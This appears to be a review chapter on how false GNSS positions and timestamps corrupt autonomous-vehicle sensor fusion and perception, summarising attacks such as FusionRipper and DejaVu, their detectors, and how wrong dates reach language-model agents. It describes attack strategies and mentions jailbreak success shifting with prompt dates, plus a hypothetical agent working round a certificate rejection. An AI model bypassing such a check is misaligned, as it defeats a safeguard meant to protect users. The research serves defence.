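A filter also needs a way to recover when its own estimate is wrong. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot used in drones and other vehicles, explains that the filter ignores a GPS position outside its gate. If the disagreement lasts, usually for about seven seconds, the filter resets its position and velocity to the GPS values. The reset corrects an inertial estimate that has drifted, but it also means that the filter can accept a false signal that persists. Users can set the filter to shorten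 an oversized innovation to the gate's limit instead of rejecting the fix. ArduPilot recommends this when poor sensors cause repeated loss of GPS, but warns that it makes the filter more susceptible to GPS errors.

### The takeover effect

Shen and colleagues tested how often sensor fusion withstands false GPS positions in practice. They used the fusion filter from Apollo, the self-driving software that the Chinese company Baidu develops and runs in its robotaxis. The filter has a published error of 5.4 centimetres. The researchers divided a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, into overlapping ten-second windows and searched each window for the sequence of false GPS positions that would push the filter's position estimate furthest sideways. On a local road, a sideways error of about 0.9 metres is enough to put a car off the paved surface.

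In 76% of the windows, the error stayed below that distance even under the worst sequence. The first false fix could typically move the estimate by no more than 0.06 metres, and the LiDAR removed most of the error before the next one. In a simulated drive with no sensor noise, the error never exceeded 0.076 metres in any window. These results support the argument for fusion, but in 14% of the real windows the error exceeded two metres, and in all of those it grew roughly exponentially.

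In the later part of those windows, the gate rejected the LiDAR's positions. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect, because the false source ends up controlling the estimate while the filter discards the correct one. The one-dimensional formulas show how this can happen. Suppose false fixes have moved the estimate 0.5 metres from the truth while the LiDAR was uncertain. The LiDAR then recovers and supplies a correct position with a variance of 0.01, but P has also fallen to 0.01 by then. The three-sigma gate is 3√0.02 ≈ 0.42 metres, so the filter rejects the correct position as an outlier. From then on, only the spoofed GPS can update the estimate. The filter also estimates velocity, so the false fixes can distort its predicted path too.

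The study examined four possible causes: the filter's uncertainty at the start, the LiDAR's stated uncertainty, the disagreement between the LiDAR and the filter, and the IMU's readings. Only the two uncertainties were statistically significant in both tests. High filter uncertainty multiplied the odds of a takeover by about 21, and high LiDAR uncertainty by about 12. These results come from a single short drive, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere, but the formula for K predicts this pattern.

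### FusionRipper

Shen and colleagues turned this finding into an attack called FusionRipper, in which the attacker follows a car, waits for signs that its filter has become uncertain, and only then increases the false offset. If 24% of ten-second windows are vulnerable, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of the twelve windows in two minutes is vulnerable is 1 − 0.76¹², or about 96%. Vulnerable moments tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how an attacker who waits can succeed in most attempts even if the filter is secure most of the time.

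The researchers replayed recordings of six drives with false GPS positions added. They allowed at least two minutes per attempt and used the best attack setting for each drive. The position estimate moved far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every drive, and far enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. On the Baidu recording, randomly chosen false positions succeeded in only 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively.

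These rates apply to an attacker who already knows the best setting, which was different for each of the six drives. When the researchers chose the setting from trials on other drives, the average success rate fell to 84.2% for the off-road attack and 80.7% for the wrong-way attack.

An error in the estimated position moves the car in the opposite direction. If the filter wrongly places the car half a metre to the right of the lane's centre, the controller steers left until the estimate is centred, which leaves the real car half a metre too far left. Apollo's perception software can't correct this, because it only detects obstacles and relies on the localisation software for the car's position in the lane. In a simulator, a car running the complete Apollo system hit a road barrier in one run and a stop sign in another.

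According to the *FusionRipper* project page, the researchers did not attack a real car, and their finding applies only to highly automated vehicles that steer by a fused global position. The attack does not apply to driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot because they usually keep to their lane with cameras and rely on a human to take over.

### The Ghost Navigator

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the IMU's readings and takeovers. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator*. In their tests of a car that was turning and changing speed, takeovers occurred 16.7% of the time, even though sensor noise had barely changed. They then simulated data without sensor noise and found that the weight on GPS positions rose as the car accelerated. The filter's prediction step depends on the car's motion, so P can grow faster during some manoeuvres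 than others.

In the real data, higher speeds also produced slightly larger errors. The researchers recorded a vehicle at five steady speeds from 0.5 to 4.5 metres per second and gave Apollo's filter the same false input each time. The errors were about five metres and differed by well under a metre.

They used these findings to time an attack for when the target accelerates or cruises at speed, and tested it on Apollo's filter, an open-source alternative called Shenlan, and a filter they had built for simulation. According to the project page for *The Ghost Navigator*, Apollo's filter and the researchers' own use GPS velocity as well as position and account for the Earth's rotation, while Shenlan does neither. These differences gave no protection, as the attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts on Apollo's filter and in all attempts on the other two. These figures are close to a worst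 case because the researchers had first searched for the best moment and setting for each attack.

They also ran their attack against FusionRipper on one Baidu dataset:

| | FusionRipper | Ghost Navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Success, off-road attack | 59.5% | 82.0% |
| Success, wrong-way attack | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Mean time, off-road attack | 20.2 s (standard deviation 12.3) | 16.6 s (3.6) |
| Mean time, wrong-way attack | 24.5 s (13.2) | 21.8 s (2.9) |

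The newer attack is only a few seconds faster on average, but its timing is much more consistent. Some FusionRipper attempts took nearly 80 seconds, while no attempt with the newer attack took more than 32.

FusionRipper's 59.5% success rate in this comparison is far below the 97% or more that its inventors, Shen and colleagues, reported, mainly because the two studies measured different things. Shen and colleagues used the best setting for each of six drives and gave each attempt at least two minutes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues took one setting from the earlier paper, applied it to one dataset from random starting points, and did not say how long each attempt was given. They also added three times the normal error to the false positions, to represent a spoofer with imperfect aim.

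That added error explains part of the gap. When Shen and colleagues tripled the error in their own tests on the Baidu recording, FusionRipper's success fell from 98.0% to 84.3% for the off-road attack and from 97.0% to 74.2% for the wrong-way attack. The imported setting probably accounts for much of the rest, because FusionRipper is so sensitive to it. The comparison also favours the newer attack, because its designers had tuned its setting and started it only in the phases of driving they had identified as vulnerable. The comparison is good evidence that timing matters, but it does not show that FusionRipper's original rates were wrong.

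Zhang, Cheng and colleagues went further than the earlier study by testing a real vehicle. They installed Apollo 6.0 on a small experimental chassis with a top speed of 4.5 metres per second, about 16 kilometres an hour, and drove it on a new road inside their research institute that was not yet open to the public. The vehicle hit roadside obstacles both when setting off and when turning. Because the law restricts GPS transmissions, the researchers inserted the false positions into the vehicle's data instead of transmitting a radio signal. The test shows that a false position can pass through the complete driving system and change how a real vehicle moves, but not that a spoofer could make a moving car's receiver produce those positions. The researchers give no success rate for these runs.

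*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) cites both attacks as evidence that agreement among a vehicle's own numbers may not be enough to show that its position is correct. Shen and colleagues suggest checking the fused position against something outside the filter, such as lane markings in camera images.

### When a sensor error reaches the vehicle's motion

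Like GPS spoofing, most published sensor attacks have to get past the vehicle's other sensors and software to affect its movement. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they graphed the error's path from the sensor through localisation, perception and planning to the vehicle's movement, and noted what must be true for the error to pass each step.

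In these graphs, three properties largely determine how far an error propagates. Precision is how closely the attacker can control the error. Continuity is whether the error persists from one measurement to the next. Intensity is how far the error exceeds the faults that occur in normal operation. Fusion is a step in the graph, and an error usually gets past it only if the false source dominates the combined result.

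Continuity matters because a Kalman filter quickly corrects a brief fault. If the LiDAR is working well, a 0.1-metre shift in the estimate caused by a single false fix almost disappears after a second. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider the main difficulty in GPS spoofing to be keeping the false signal going while the error grows slowly enough to pass the gate.

The evidence from FusionRipper and the Ghost Navigator is weakest on the attacker's precision. Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker could place the false position to within about 6 centimetres, and their harshest test raised this error to about 17 centimetres. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write that environmental noise and limited knowledge of the target's equipment often restrict real GNSS spoofing to metre-level precision. An attack that aims for an error of half a metre but may miss by a metre will often trip the gate or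 push the car the wrong way. The published success rates therefore probably overstate what a spoofer could achieve over the air.

How strong an attack must be to push a car off the road depends on the road as well as the filter. Shen and colleagues calculate that a car leaves the pavement after a sideways error of about 0.9 metres on a local road but about 1.9 metres on a highway, where lanes and shoulders are wider.

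Once a sustained position error gets through fusion, little else prevents it from causing harm. The wrong position feeds directly into steering and route planning, so it can take the vehicle off the road almost anywhere, whereas a misread traffic sign causes harm only in certain scenes, such as at a junction with crossing traffic.

Other parts of a real driving system may still reduce errors that would go uncorrected in a simplified test. Apollo, for example, smooths the tracks of other road users before predicting their movements, and may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. Researchers often test an attack on a single component or a simple chain of components, without these safeguards. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, only four had been tested against sensor fusion. A high success rate against one sensor is therefore poor evidence that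 an attack would change how a vehicle moves.

The graphs are expert judgements. Two specialists drew each one separately and then settled their differences. The method doesn't estimate the probability that an error will pass a given step. The review also leaves out end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Such a network may have no separate fusion step or gate that could stop an error.

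In the conventional systems that the review covers, a false position also affects software unrelated to steering. A car uses its own pose to place the objects it detects on the map, and sometimes to correct LiDAR scans for its own motion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues added errors of less than one metre to a car's pose in recordings of real traffic. The detection and tracking software worked correctly, but in one case the car's software predicted that another vehicle was about to accelerate towards the car.

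## How false position and time corrupt what a perception network sees

A perception network is a neural network that turns camera images and LiDAR scans into a list of nearby objects with their types, positions and sizes. Most of these networks do not take the time or the car's position as input, but they depend on both because other software uses the car's estimated motion to assemble each LiDAR scan and timestamps to match images with scans. If the time or position is false, the network can receive a distorted scene even when every camera and LiDAR measurement is genuine.

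### LiDAR motion correction

A typical LiDAR spins and measures the distance to whatever its laser beams hit in each direction. One full turn is called a sweep. The car moves during the sweep, so the scanner takes its first and last measurements from different places. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a scanner that turns 20 times a second. The car moves 1.5 metres during each sweep.

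Suppose the scanner starts and ends its turn facing a wall. The wall is 40 metres away at the first measurement and 38.5 metres away at the last. Without a correction, the scan would show a 1.5-metre step in the wall.

The scanner sends its data in packets, each covering a narrow slice of the circle. One common model produces 76 packets per turn. For each packet, the software looks up the car's estimated pose at that moment and works out how far the car had moved and turned since a reference moment, such as the start of the sweep. It then shifts every point in the packet:

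p′ = Rₙp + tₙ

Here p is the point measured from the car at the time of packet n, and p′ is the same point relative to the car's pose at the reference moment. Rₙ is the car's rotation between the two moments, and tₙ is its displacement. For the last packet in the example, tₙ is 1.5 metres forward, which moves the wall from 38.5 metres back to 40 metres.

Rₙ and tₙ come from the trajectory, the series of poses that the localisation software estimates from GNSS, motion sensors and map matching. The corrected scan and everything the network computes from it therefore depend on the trajectory as well as the laser measurements. An error in tₙ moves every point in the packet by the same amount, while an error in Rₙ moves distant points more than near ones. A rotation error of 0.01 radians, just over half a degree, shifts a point 30 metres away by 30 centimetres.

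The correction uses only the change in pose during the sweep, so a constant position error cancels out. If a spoofer shifts every estimated position half a metre to the left, the displacement between any two packets is still right. The software places the objects wrongly on the map, but correctly relative to the car. To distort the scan itself, the error has to change during the sweep, which lasts a twentieth of a second. Even during a takeover of the position filter, an offset that grows by half a metre per second changes by only 2.5 centimetres in one sweep.

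### The 2021 trajectory study

Li, Wen and colleagues tested whether small trajectory errors could make a detector miss cars. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Its publishers had already corrected the scans for motion, so the researchers put the distortion back and corrected it again using a slightly false trajectory. They split each scan into 100 packets and limited the false displacement to 10 centimetres and the false rotation to 0.01 radians, or roughly half a degree.

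The researchers used the detector they were attacking, PointRCNN, to choose the errors. They knew its parameters, and every step from the trajectory to the detections is differentiable, so they could calculate which small change to each pose would most increase the detector's mistakes, apply it and repeat. For comparison, they added random errors of similar size. The table gives the detector's average precision for the cars easiest to detect, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones.

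| Error in the trajectory | Chosen to mislead the detector | Random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Position only | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Rotation only | 2.4 | 12.3 |
| Position and rotation | 0.2 | 5.7 |

Random position errors lowered the detector's score by 64%, while errors an attacker chose using knowledge of the network lowered it by 75%. Most of the damage therefore came from the detector's low tolerance for distorted scans, and the attacker's knowledge added comparatively little. The tolerance may be low because detectors usually learn from datasets such as nuScenes, whose publishers have already removed the distortion.

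The errors also worked against a detector they were not designed for. The researchers computed them against PointRCNN, which processes laser points individually, and then applied them to PointPillar++, which groups the points into vertical columns. PointPillar++'s average score over ten types of object fell from 35.4 to 14.8. Its score for cars fell from 80.0 to 45.0 and its score for pedestrians from 66.9 to 18.6, although the researchers had optimised the errors only against car detection. They attribute the larger loss for pedestrians to size, because a small object reflects fewer laser points and a slight shift disturbs its shape more.

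Whether a spoofer could produce such a trajectory is much less clear. The dataset has labels for only two moments per second, so the researchers treated each sweep as lasting half a second instead of a twentieth. An error that grows by 10 centimetres in half a second implies a false velocity of 0.2 metres per second. In a real sweep it would imply 2 metres per second, which would conflict with the readings from the car's motion sensors. The most damaging errors also differ from packet to packet, so the estimated path would have to jitter by centimetres within milliseconds. GNSS receivers rarely compute more than about 20 positions a second and motion sensors fill the gaps, so a spoofer has little control over such short intervals. A smooth error curve worked almost as well in the study, lowering the score to 12.5, but it too has to fit within one sweep.

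The study used only recorded data. The later Ghost Navigator experiment put false positions into a real vehicle's data but measured the vehicle's steering, not its object detection. Neither study shows whether the effect would occur on a road.

### How a car pairs images with scans

Time errors are a more direct threat to perception, because even a constant error can do harm. Car cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second and LiDARs complete 10 to 20 sweeps, so most images have no scan from exactly the same moment. The fusion software keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. For each image, with timestamp t_C, it picks the scan whose timestamp t_L is nearest and accepts the pair if

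|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

where τ is a fixed tolerance. ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source software for robots, includes a standard component that does this. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, set its tolerance to 100 milliseconds in their experiments. The component compares only the timestamps and never checks whether the image and the scan show the same scene.

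Shahriar and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a laser scan taken at 163 milliseconds, which an attacker relabels as 183. Suppose the camera took images at 160 and 190 milliseconds. The software should pair the scan with the image from 160, three milliseconds away, but the false timestamp makes it choose the image from 190. It computes a gap of seven milliseconds, when the true gap is 27. Checking the laser data would reveal nothing wrong, because the attacker changed only the timestamp.

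The resulting position error is the time gap multiplied by the speed at which the car and the object approach each other. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, 27 milliseconds gives an error of 0.54 metres and 100 milliseconds gives

20 m/s × 0.1 s = 2 m

A position error of two metres is enough to turn a correct detection into a miss in most tests. Researchers usually compare the detector's box around an object with a hand-labelled one, and divide the volume the boxes share by the total volume they cover. For a car four metres long, a box of the right size that is two metres too far forward shares two metres of a combined six, a ratio of one third. Tests commonly require at least 0.5 or 0.7. A low score can therefore mean that the network detected the car but in the wrong place.

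Sensors do not always have to measure at the same moment to be correctly aligned. Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, describe a system that averages the objects found in two camera images 100 milliseconds apart and combines the result with one LiDAR scan. The scan should fall halfway between the images. Earlier definitions measured every sensor against a single reference time, so they gave this system a misalignment of 50 milliseconds even when it was working perfectly. The researchers let the designer state the intended relation instead. If the images have timestamps t₁ and t₂, the misalignment is

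t_L − ½(t₁ + t₂)

This is zero when the system works as designed, but also when all three measurements are equally late, so the system needs a separate limit on the age of its data. Both calculations also require correct timestamps.

### Late data without an attacker

Ordinary delays can misalign sensors too. In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) examined a 30-minute log, recorded in a busy area, from a vehicle belonging to the robotaxi company Zoox. The cameras and LiDARs had synchronised clocks and took their measurements in a coordinated sequence, but processing and transmission delays sometimes made the camera or LiDAR data one frame late, which is 100 milliseconds on these vehicles.

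The researchers then tested a detector with camera images that were always 100 milliseconds old. They measured its performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real objects found.

| Detector and camera data | Cars | Cyclists and motorcyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, images on time | 52.8% | 32.1% | 28.2% |
| Standard training, images 100 ms late | 36.6% | 14.1% | 6.3% |
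| Some late data in training, images 100 ms late | 52.1% | 32.1% | 26.8% |
| Standard training, camera ignored | 52.9% | 30.9% | 30.1% |

Late images were worse than no images. Adding 1.25 deliberately late examples to the training set for every 100 normal ones almost removed the problem. The company's researchers recommend using late data up to a limit, such as 150 milliseconds, and ignoring the sensor beyond that.

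Both versions of the detector also received the time difference between the image and each LiDAR point as an input. A pedestrian walks only about 15 centimetres in 100 milliseconds, so part of the standard detector's loss may have come from time differences absent from its training data. The remedy is also limited as a defence against attack, because the detector learned to handle late data whose timestamps were correct. If an attacker relabels an old image as new, the time difference will look normal, a case the study did not test. The rule for ignoring a late sensor would also fail, because it uses the same timestamps.

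### DejaVu and its three trust assumptions

The paper by Shahriar and colleagues, accepted for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, presents an attack called DejaVu that changes the timing of sensor data and leaves the data themselves alone. The paper identifies three assumptions on which camera and LiDAR fusion relies:

1. The car's internal network gives every computer the same time. Cars usually do this with gPTP, a version of PTP.
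2. The computer attached to each sensor puts accurate timestamps on its messages.
3. The messaging software delivers data that are authentic, unaltered and fresh.

An attacker can falsify the timing of sensor data in several ways. gPTP has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so another device on the network can pose as the master clock. Authenticated forms of PTP address this gap. An attacker who has taken over a sensor's computer can write any timestamp. ROS 2 does not authenticate its messages by default, so a malicious program can send old scans under the LiDAR's name with new timestamps.

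The researchers violated the clock assumption on a test network of four small computers connected by automotive Ethernet. One computer replayed recorded camera images, another replayed LiDAR scans and a third paired them. The fourth took over as master clock and repeatedly set the time back by 0.2 seconds. ROS 2 does not let a sensor publish a message dated earlier than its last one, so the camera and LiDAR computers stopped publishing until their clocks caught up, then resumed at slightly different moments. The pairing software then matched images and scans taken at well-separated moments because their timestamps were almost the same, and the true time gap between them rose sharply.

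In the same network, the researchers also falsified timestamps, adding five seconds to those of eleven LiDAR messages while continuing to send current scans. The software matched images to the wrong scans, although both streams had arrived in the correct order.

### One frame of delay

To measure the effect on perception, the researchers delayed the camera or LiDAR data in two public datasets by one to five frames. They tested an older detector, MVXNet, on the German KITTI dataset and a more advanced one, BEVFusion, on nuScenes, and scored both by average precision.

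| Detector | Object | No delay | LiDAR one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | Cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet | Pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVXNet | Cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion | Cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion | Pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion | Motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Delaying the camera instead made almost no difference to MVXNet and lowered BEVFusion's score for cars by 7.4%. When both sensors were one frame late, BEVFusion's score for cars fell to 9.6. The current image had apparently helped the network correct some positions when only the LiDAR was late.

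These figures do not allow a fair comparison of the two detectors, because the study gives the delays in frames. KITTI's LiDAR turns about ten times a second, so one frame is about 100 milliseconds. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, so a frame in that dataset may be five times as long.

The scores also combine two kinds of failure. In an example with LiDAR data five frames late, the network missed some cars and drew boxes near the earlier positions of others. Both failures are dangerous, but a planner may still slow down for a car reported in the wrong place, whereas a missed car gives it no reason to slow down.

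A separate study, *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the effect depends heavily on the detector's design. The study ran four detectors on four KITTI traffic scenes with delays of 200 to 1,600 milliseconds. The detectors differ in the stage at which they combine sensor data. The table gives recall, the share of real objects found, for the urban traffic scene.

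| Detector | What it combines | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Finished detections from each sensor | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frustum ConvNet | Camera detections, then the LiDAR points behind them | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| EPNet | Partly processed features | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| VirConv-L | Raw data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

LiDAR delays did more harm than camera delays on average, as in the DejaVu experiments. But late camera images hurt CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet just as badly, and the Zoox detector lost most of its ability to find pedestrians when its images were late. A manufacturer can't assume that protecting the LiDAR's timing alone is enough.

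Finkenzeller and colleagues say VirConv-L is resilient because early fusion gives the network raw data from both sensors, so it can use one to correct for errors in the other. The evidence is thin, because they tested only one detector of each type. VirConv-L kept a recall of 0.74 in urban traffic with LiDAR data 1.6 seconds old. A scan that old cannot show where moving cars are now, so the network must have obtained their positions from its other input, and the researchers do not establish how.

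Longer delays sometimes improved the scores. EPNet's highway recall was 0.55 when the camera was 400 milliseconds late but 0.79 when it was 1,600 milliseconds late. The researchers found cases where a second car had reached the spot where the first had been, so the image and the scan matched again even though they showed different vehicles. The detectors process each moment separately, so they have no memory that could reveal the substitution.

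### Tracking and simulated driving

Tracking software links detections from successive frames to follow each vehicle and estimate its speed. Shahriar and colleagues tested a tracker called MMF-JDT on KITTI and found that it relied more on the camera. When images were three frames late, its tracking accuracy for cars fell by 73%. This measure counts missed objects, false detections and vehicles mistaken for one another.

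When the researchers delayed both sensors by the same five frames, accuracy fell by only 1.4%. With random delays of up to five frames, it fell by 60.5% because the frames no longer arrived in a consistent order. Equal delays can still be dangerous despite the small loss in accuracy. Five frames of KITTI data last about half a second, so even an internally consistent track with that delay would put a car approaching at 20 metres per second ten metres from its true position.

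The researchers also ran the attack on Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulation of Tokyo's Nishi-Shinjuku district. They broke the messaging assumption by replaying earlier LiDAR scans with current timestamps. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed, which in real traffic could cause a rear-end collision.

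Old scans also disrupted the localisation software, which matches LiDAR data to a map. The estimated position drifted and the simulated car hit a kerb. A false time can therefore cause a false position without any interference with GNSS. The paper shows that the attack can cause these failures but does not report how often.

The researchers have not tested DejaVu on a physical vehicle. The attack is much harder to carry out than GNSS spoofing. The attacker needs access to the car's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a component altered before delivery. The attacker must also know how the sensors and network are arranged, and random network delays would make the attack's timing less precise.

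An attacker with that much access could often falsify the sensor data directly. Timing attacks still matter because they can work even when cryptography protects the data. Finkenzeller and colleagues assume that every message is authentic and unaltered, and that the attacker can only hold messages back or disturb the clocks.

### Detecting mismatched images and scans

A car can look for timing attacks by checking whether its images and scans show the same scene. Shahriar and colleagues trained a network to convert both into comparable lists of numbers. Their detector compares each of the last three images with each of the last three scans, which gives nine similarity values, and flags patterns unlike those in normal driving. They trained it only on attack-free data.

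The researchers measured the detector's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal moment. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | Constant delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.968 | 0.918 |
| nuScenes | 0.985 | 0.881 |

Random delays are harder to detect because some shifted frames still match by chance, and the rest can look like ordinary network jitter. Even the higher values could mean frequent false alarms in use. A car that checks ten pairs a second with a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

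*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a stronger detector from the same group, called AION. AION searches for the time alignment that best matches recent images to recent LiDAR scans. In normal driving, each image should best match the scan paired with it, and a delay to one sensor shifts the match. AION reached an average AUC of 0.95 over seven kinds of timing attack on either the camera or the LiDAR. Each check takes about 3.3 milliseconds, a small part of the 50 to 100 milliseconds a perception system typically has for each frame.

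AION fails when an attacker delays both sensors by the same amount. Its AUC in that case was 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, far worse than chance, because the delayed images and scans matched each other even better than normal ones. When the attacker reversed the order of frames from both sensors, the result was close to chance. The paper's headline figure of 0.92 for attacks on both sensors excludes these two cases. The earlier detector had scored well when both sensors had a constant delay, probably because that test delayed the two streams independently.

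Reversing AION's alarm would not solve the problem, because a parked car facing a still scene produces the same pattern as a delay to both sensors. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding data from motion sensors or the car's control network. If the wheels are turning but the images and scans stay the same, the sensor data is probably old. The researchers also recommend signed timestamps from hardware clocks, message sequence numbers, and slowing the car when the sensors seem out of sync.

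### Perception shared between vehicles

Time and position errors do more harm together when vehicles share what they detect. A car at a junction might receive data about a cyclist hidden from its own sensors. To use the data, the car needs the sender's position, its heading and the time of the measurement. If the heading is wrong by 0.6 degrees, an object 50 metres from the sender appears about half a metre out of place.

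*Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) explains that a receiver can calculate how old the data are from the timestamp, and how the vehicles have moved since from the poses. Correcting for both puts buildings and parked cars in the right place, but not objects that moved while the message was on its way. The paper's method keeps the corrected data as a base and lets a network make only limited changes for moving objects, so that a bad prediction does less damage. Like the methods it improves on, it needs timestamps and poses that are at least roughly correct.

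With large enough errors, shared data can be worse than none. *CoAnchor* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used V2V4Real, a dataset recorded by real vehicles. A car using only its own sensors had an average precision of 62.2. With shared data 100 milliseconds old and software that compensates for the delay, the score rose to 78.8. The researchers then added a program that first corrects the sender's pose by matching objects both vehicles have detected. Some of the matches were wrong, so the score fell to 73.2 even with no added pose error. With pose errors of about 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees, it fell to 60.7, slightly below the car on its own.

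Their own method predicts where each matched object should be now, compares the prediction with what the receiving car detects, and recalculates the sender's pose, giving less weight to matches that disagree. With the same pose error and twice the delay, it scored 67.0, better than no sharing but well below the result with accurate poses. *CoST* (2025), another paper on shared perception, notes that V2V4Real already contains pose errors, so the total error in these tests was probably larger than the amount added.

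These experiments used random errors, but an attacker could apply a constant error in a chosen direction. In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez and Arquero-Gallego (2026) showed that the false position can originate in the sender's own receiver. They transmitted counterfeit GPS signals to commercial radio units of the kind cars and roadside equipment use to exchange positions. The signals simulated vehicles travelling at 90, 145 and 200 kilometres an hour, and the units did not detect the spoofing.

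A signature on the message would not reveal that the position is false. The receiving car can check the position against its own sensors while it can see the sender or other objects that both vehicles detect. It cannot check objects hidden from its sensors this way, and those objects are the main reason for sharing the data.

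## Date, clock and location as inputs to language models and software agents

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and software agents, has no clock or sensors. It can only infer the date from its training text or find it in text that other software supplies. It therefore can't check a doubtful timestamp against its own measurements, as a car can by comparing the timestamp with the turning of its wheels.

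The current date that a language model infers is usually earlier than the real one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next verb was more likely to be past ("was") or present or future ("is", "will"). The year at which the past tense stopped being more likely differed from the end of the model's training data by an average of only ten months.

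A model whose prompt states the date may still write as if it were earlier. In tests, models gave the stated year in 94.6% of cases when asked for it, but shifted their verb tenses to match in only 1.7%.

### From the operating system to the prompt

Most applications put the date in the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's first message. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, describe how this works for many open models, including ones from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Each model comes with a chat template, a piece of code that arranges messages into the form the model expects. When a request arrives, the template reads the computer's clock and writes the date into the prompt. An error can enter at any of these points:

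1. The clock. A delay attack on NTP, or someone with administrator rights, can make it wrong.
2. The time zone. The operating system converts universal time to local time. A wrong setting can change the date by a day.
3. The template. A developer can enter a fixed date for a test and forget to remove it.
4. The conversation. If the application does not refresh the prompt, a conversation left open overnight will contain yesterday's date.
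5. Tools and files. An agent can also run a clock command or find dates in emails, logs and web pages, whose authors can write any date they like.

Location reaches the model in a similar way. An application may take it from a phone's satellite receiver, a user profile or a service that estimates it from an internet address. The model then receives a word such as "Berlin", which looks the same whether it came from a receiver a second ago or from a profile that nobody has updated for three years. Protecting the clock or the receiver does not protect the later steps between that device and the model.

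### A clock four weeks slow

Suppose an agent handles paperwork for a small company in Germany. The true date is 3 March 2026, but someone has set the computer's clock back four weeks, so the prompt gives the date as 3 February.

The agent connects to a supplier's website whose security certificate expired on 20 February. The connection software compares the expiry date with the computer's clock and accepts the certificate. The agent then finds a form that was due on 27 February. It calculates that 24 days remain and leaves the form for later, although the form is already four days late.

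The location is wrong too. The company's internet traffic leaves through a server in Ireland, so a lookup service places the office there. The agent's calculations are all correct for the inputs it received, but it adds Irish value-added tax of 23% to a €1,000 invoice instead of the German 19%, and overcharges the customer by €40.

The damage depends on where the false value enters. If only the date in the prompt were wrong, the connection software would still use the correct clock and reject the certificate, but the agent would miss the deadline. The rejection could serve as a warning that the two dates disagree, but an agent that relies on the prompt might treat it as a technical fault and look for a way round it.

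### Changing only the date

Changing the date can also change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with time. Zahran and colleagues ran six open models on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. They kept everything except the date fixed, so repeating a run with the same date gave exactly the same text.

Changing the date given to a model from one randomly chosen date in 2024 to 2026 to another switched a median of 6.6% of the test items between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Overall accuracy typically changed by only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. In safety tests on one small Llama model from Meta, 15% to 32% of previously successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) failed after a switch to another plausible date.

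Zahran and colleagues then searched about 3.7 million combinations of day, month and year for the most harmful dates. The worst lowered a larger Llama model's score on the knowledge test by 36.5 points, mostly because the model refused to answer. But that date was in the year 3846, and every date that caused a statistically significant loss was far outside 2024 to 2026, so a simple check on the year would have rejected them all. Someone who controls only the clock and has to keep the date plausible can make a model's answers less predictable, but these results provide no evidence that that person could steer the answers towards a chosen error.

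None of the eleven widely used testing systems the researchers examined fixes the date by default. A team that repeats a safety test a week later may therefore use a different prompt without realising it. The researchers recommend fixing the date, logging it and reporting it with the results.

### Stale information

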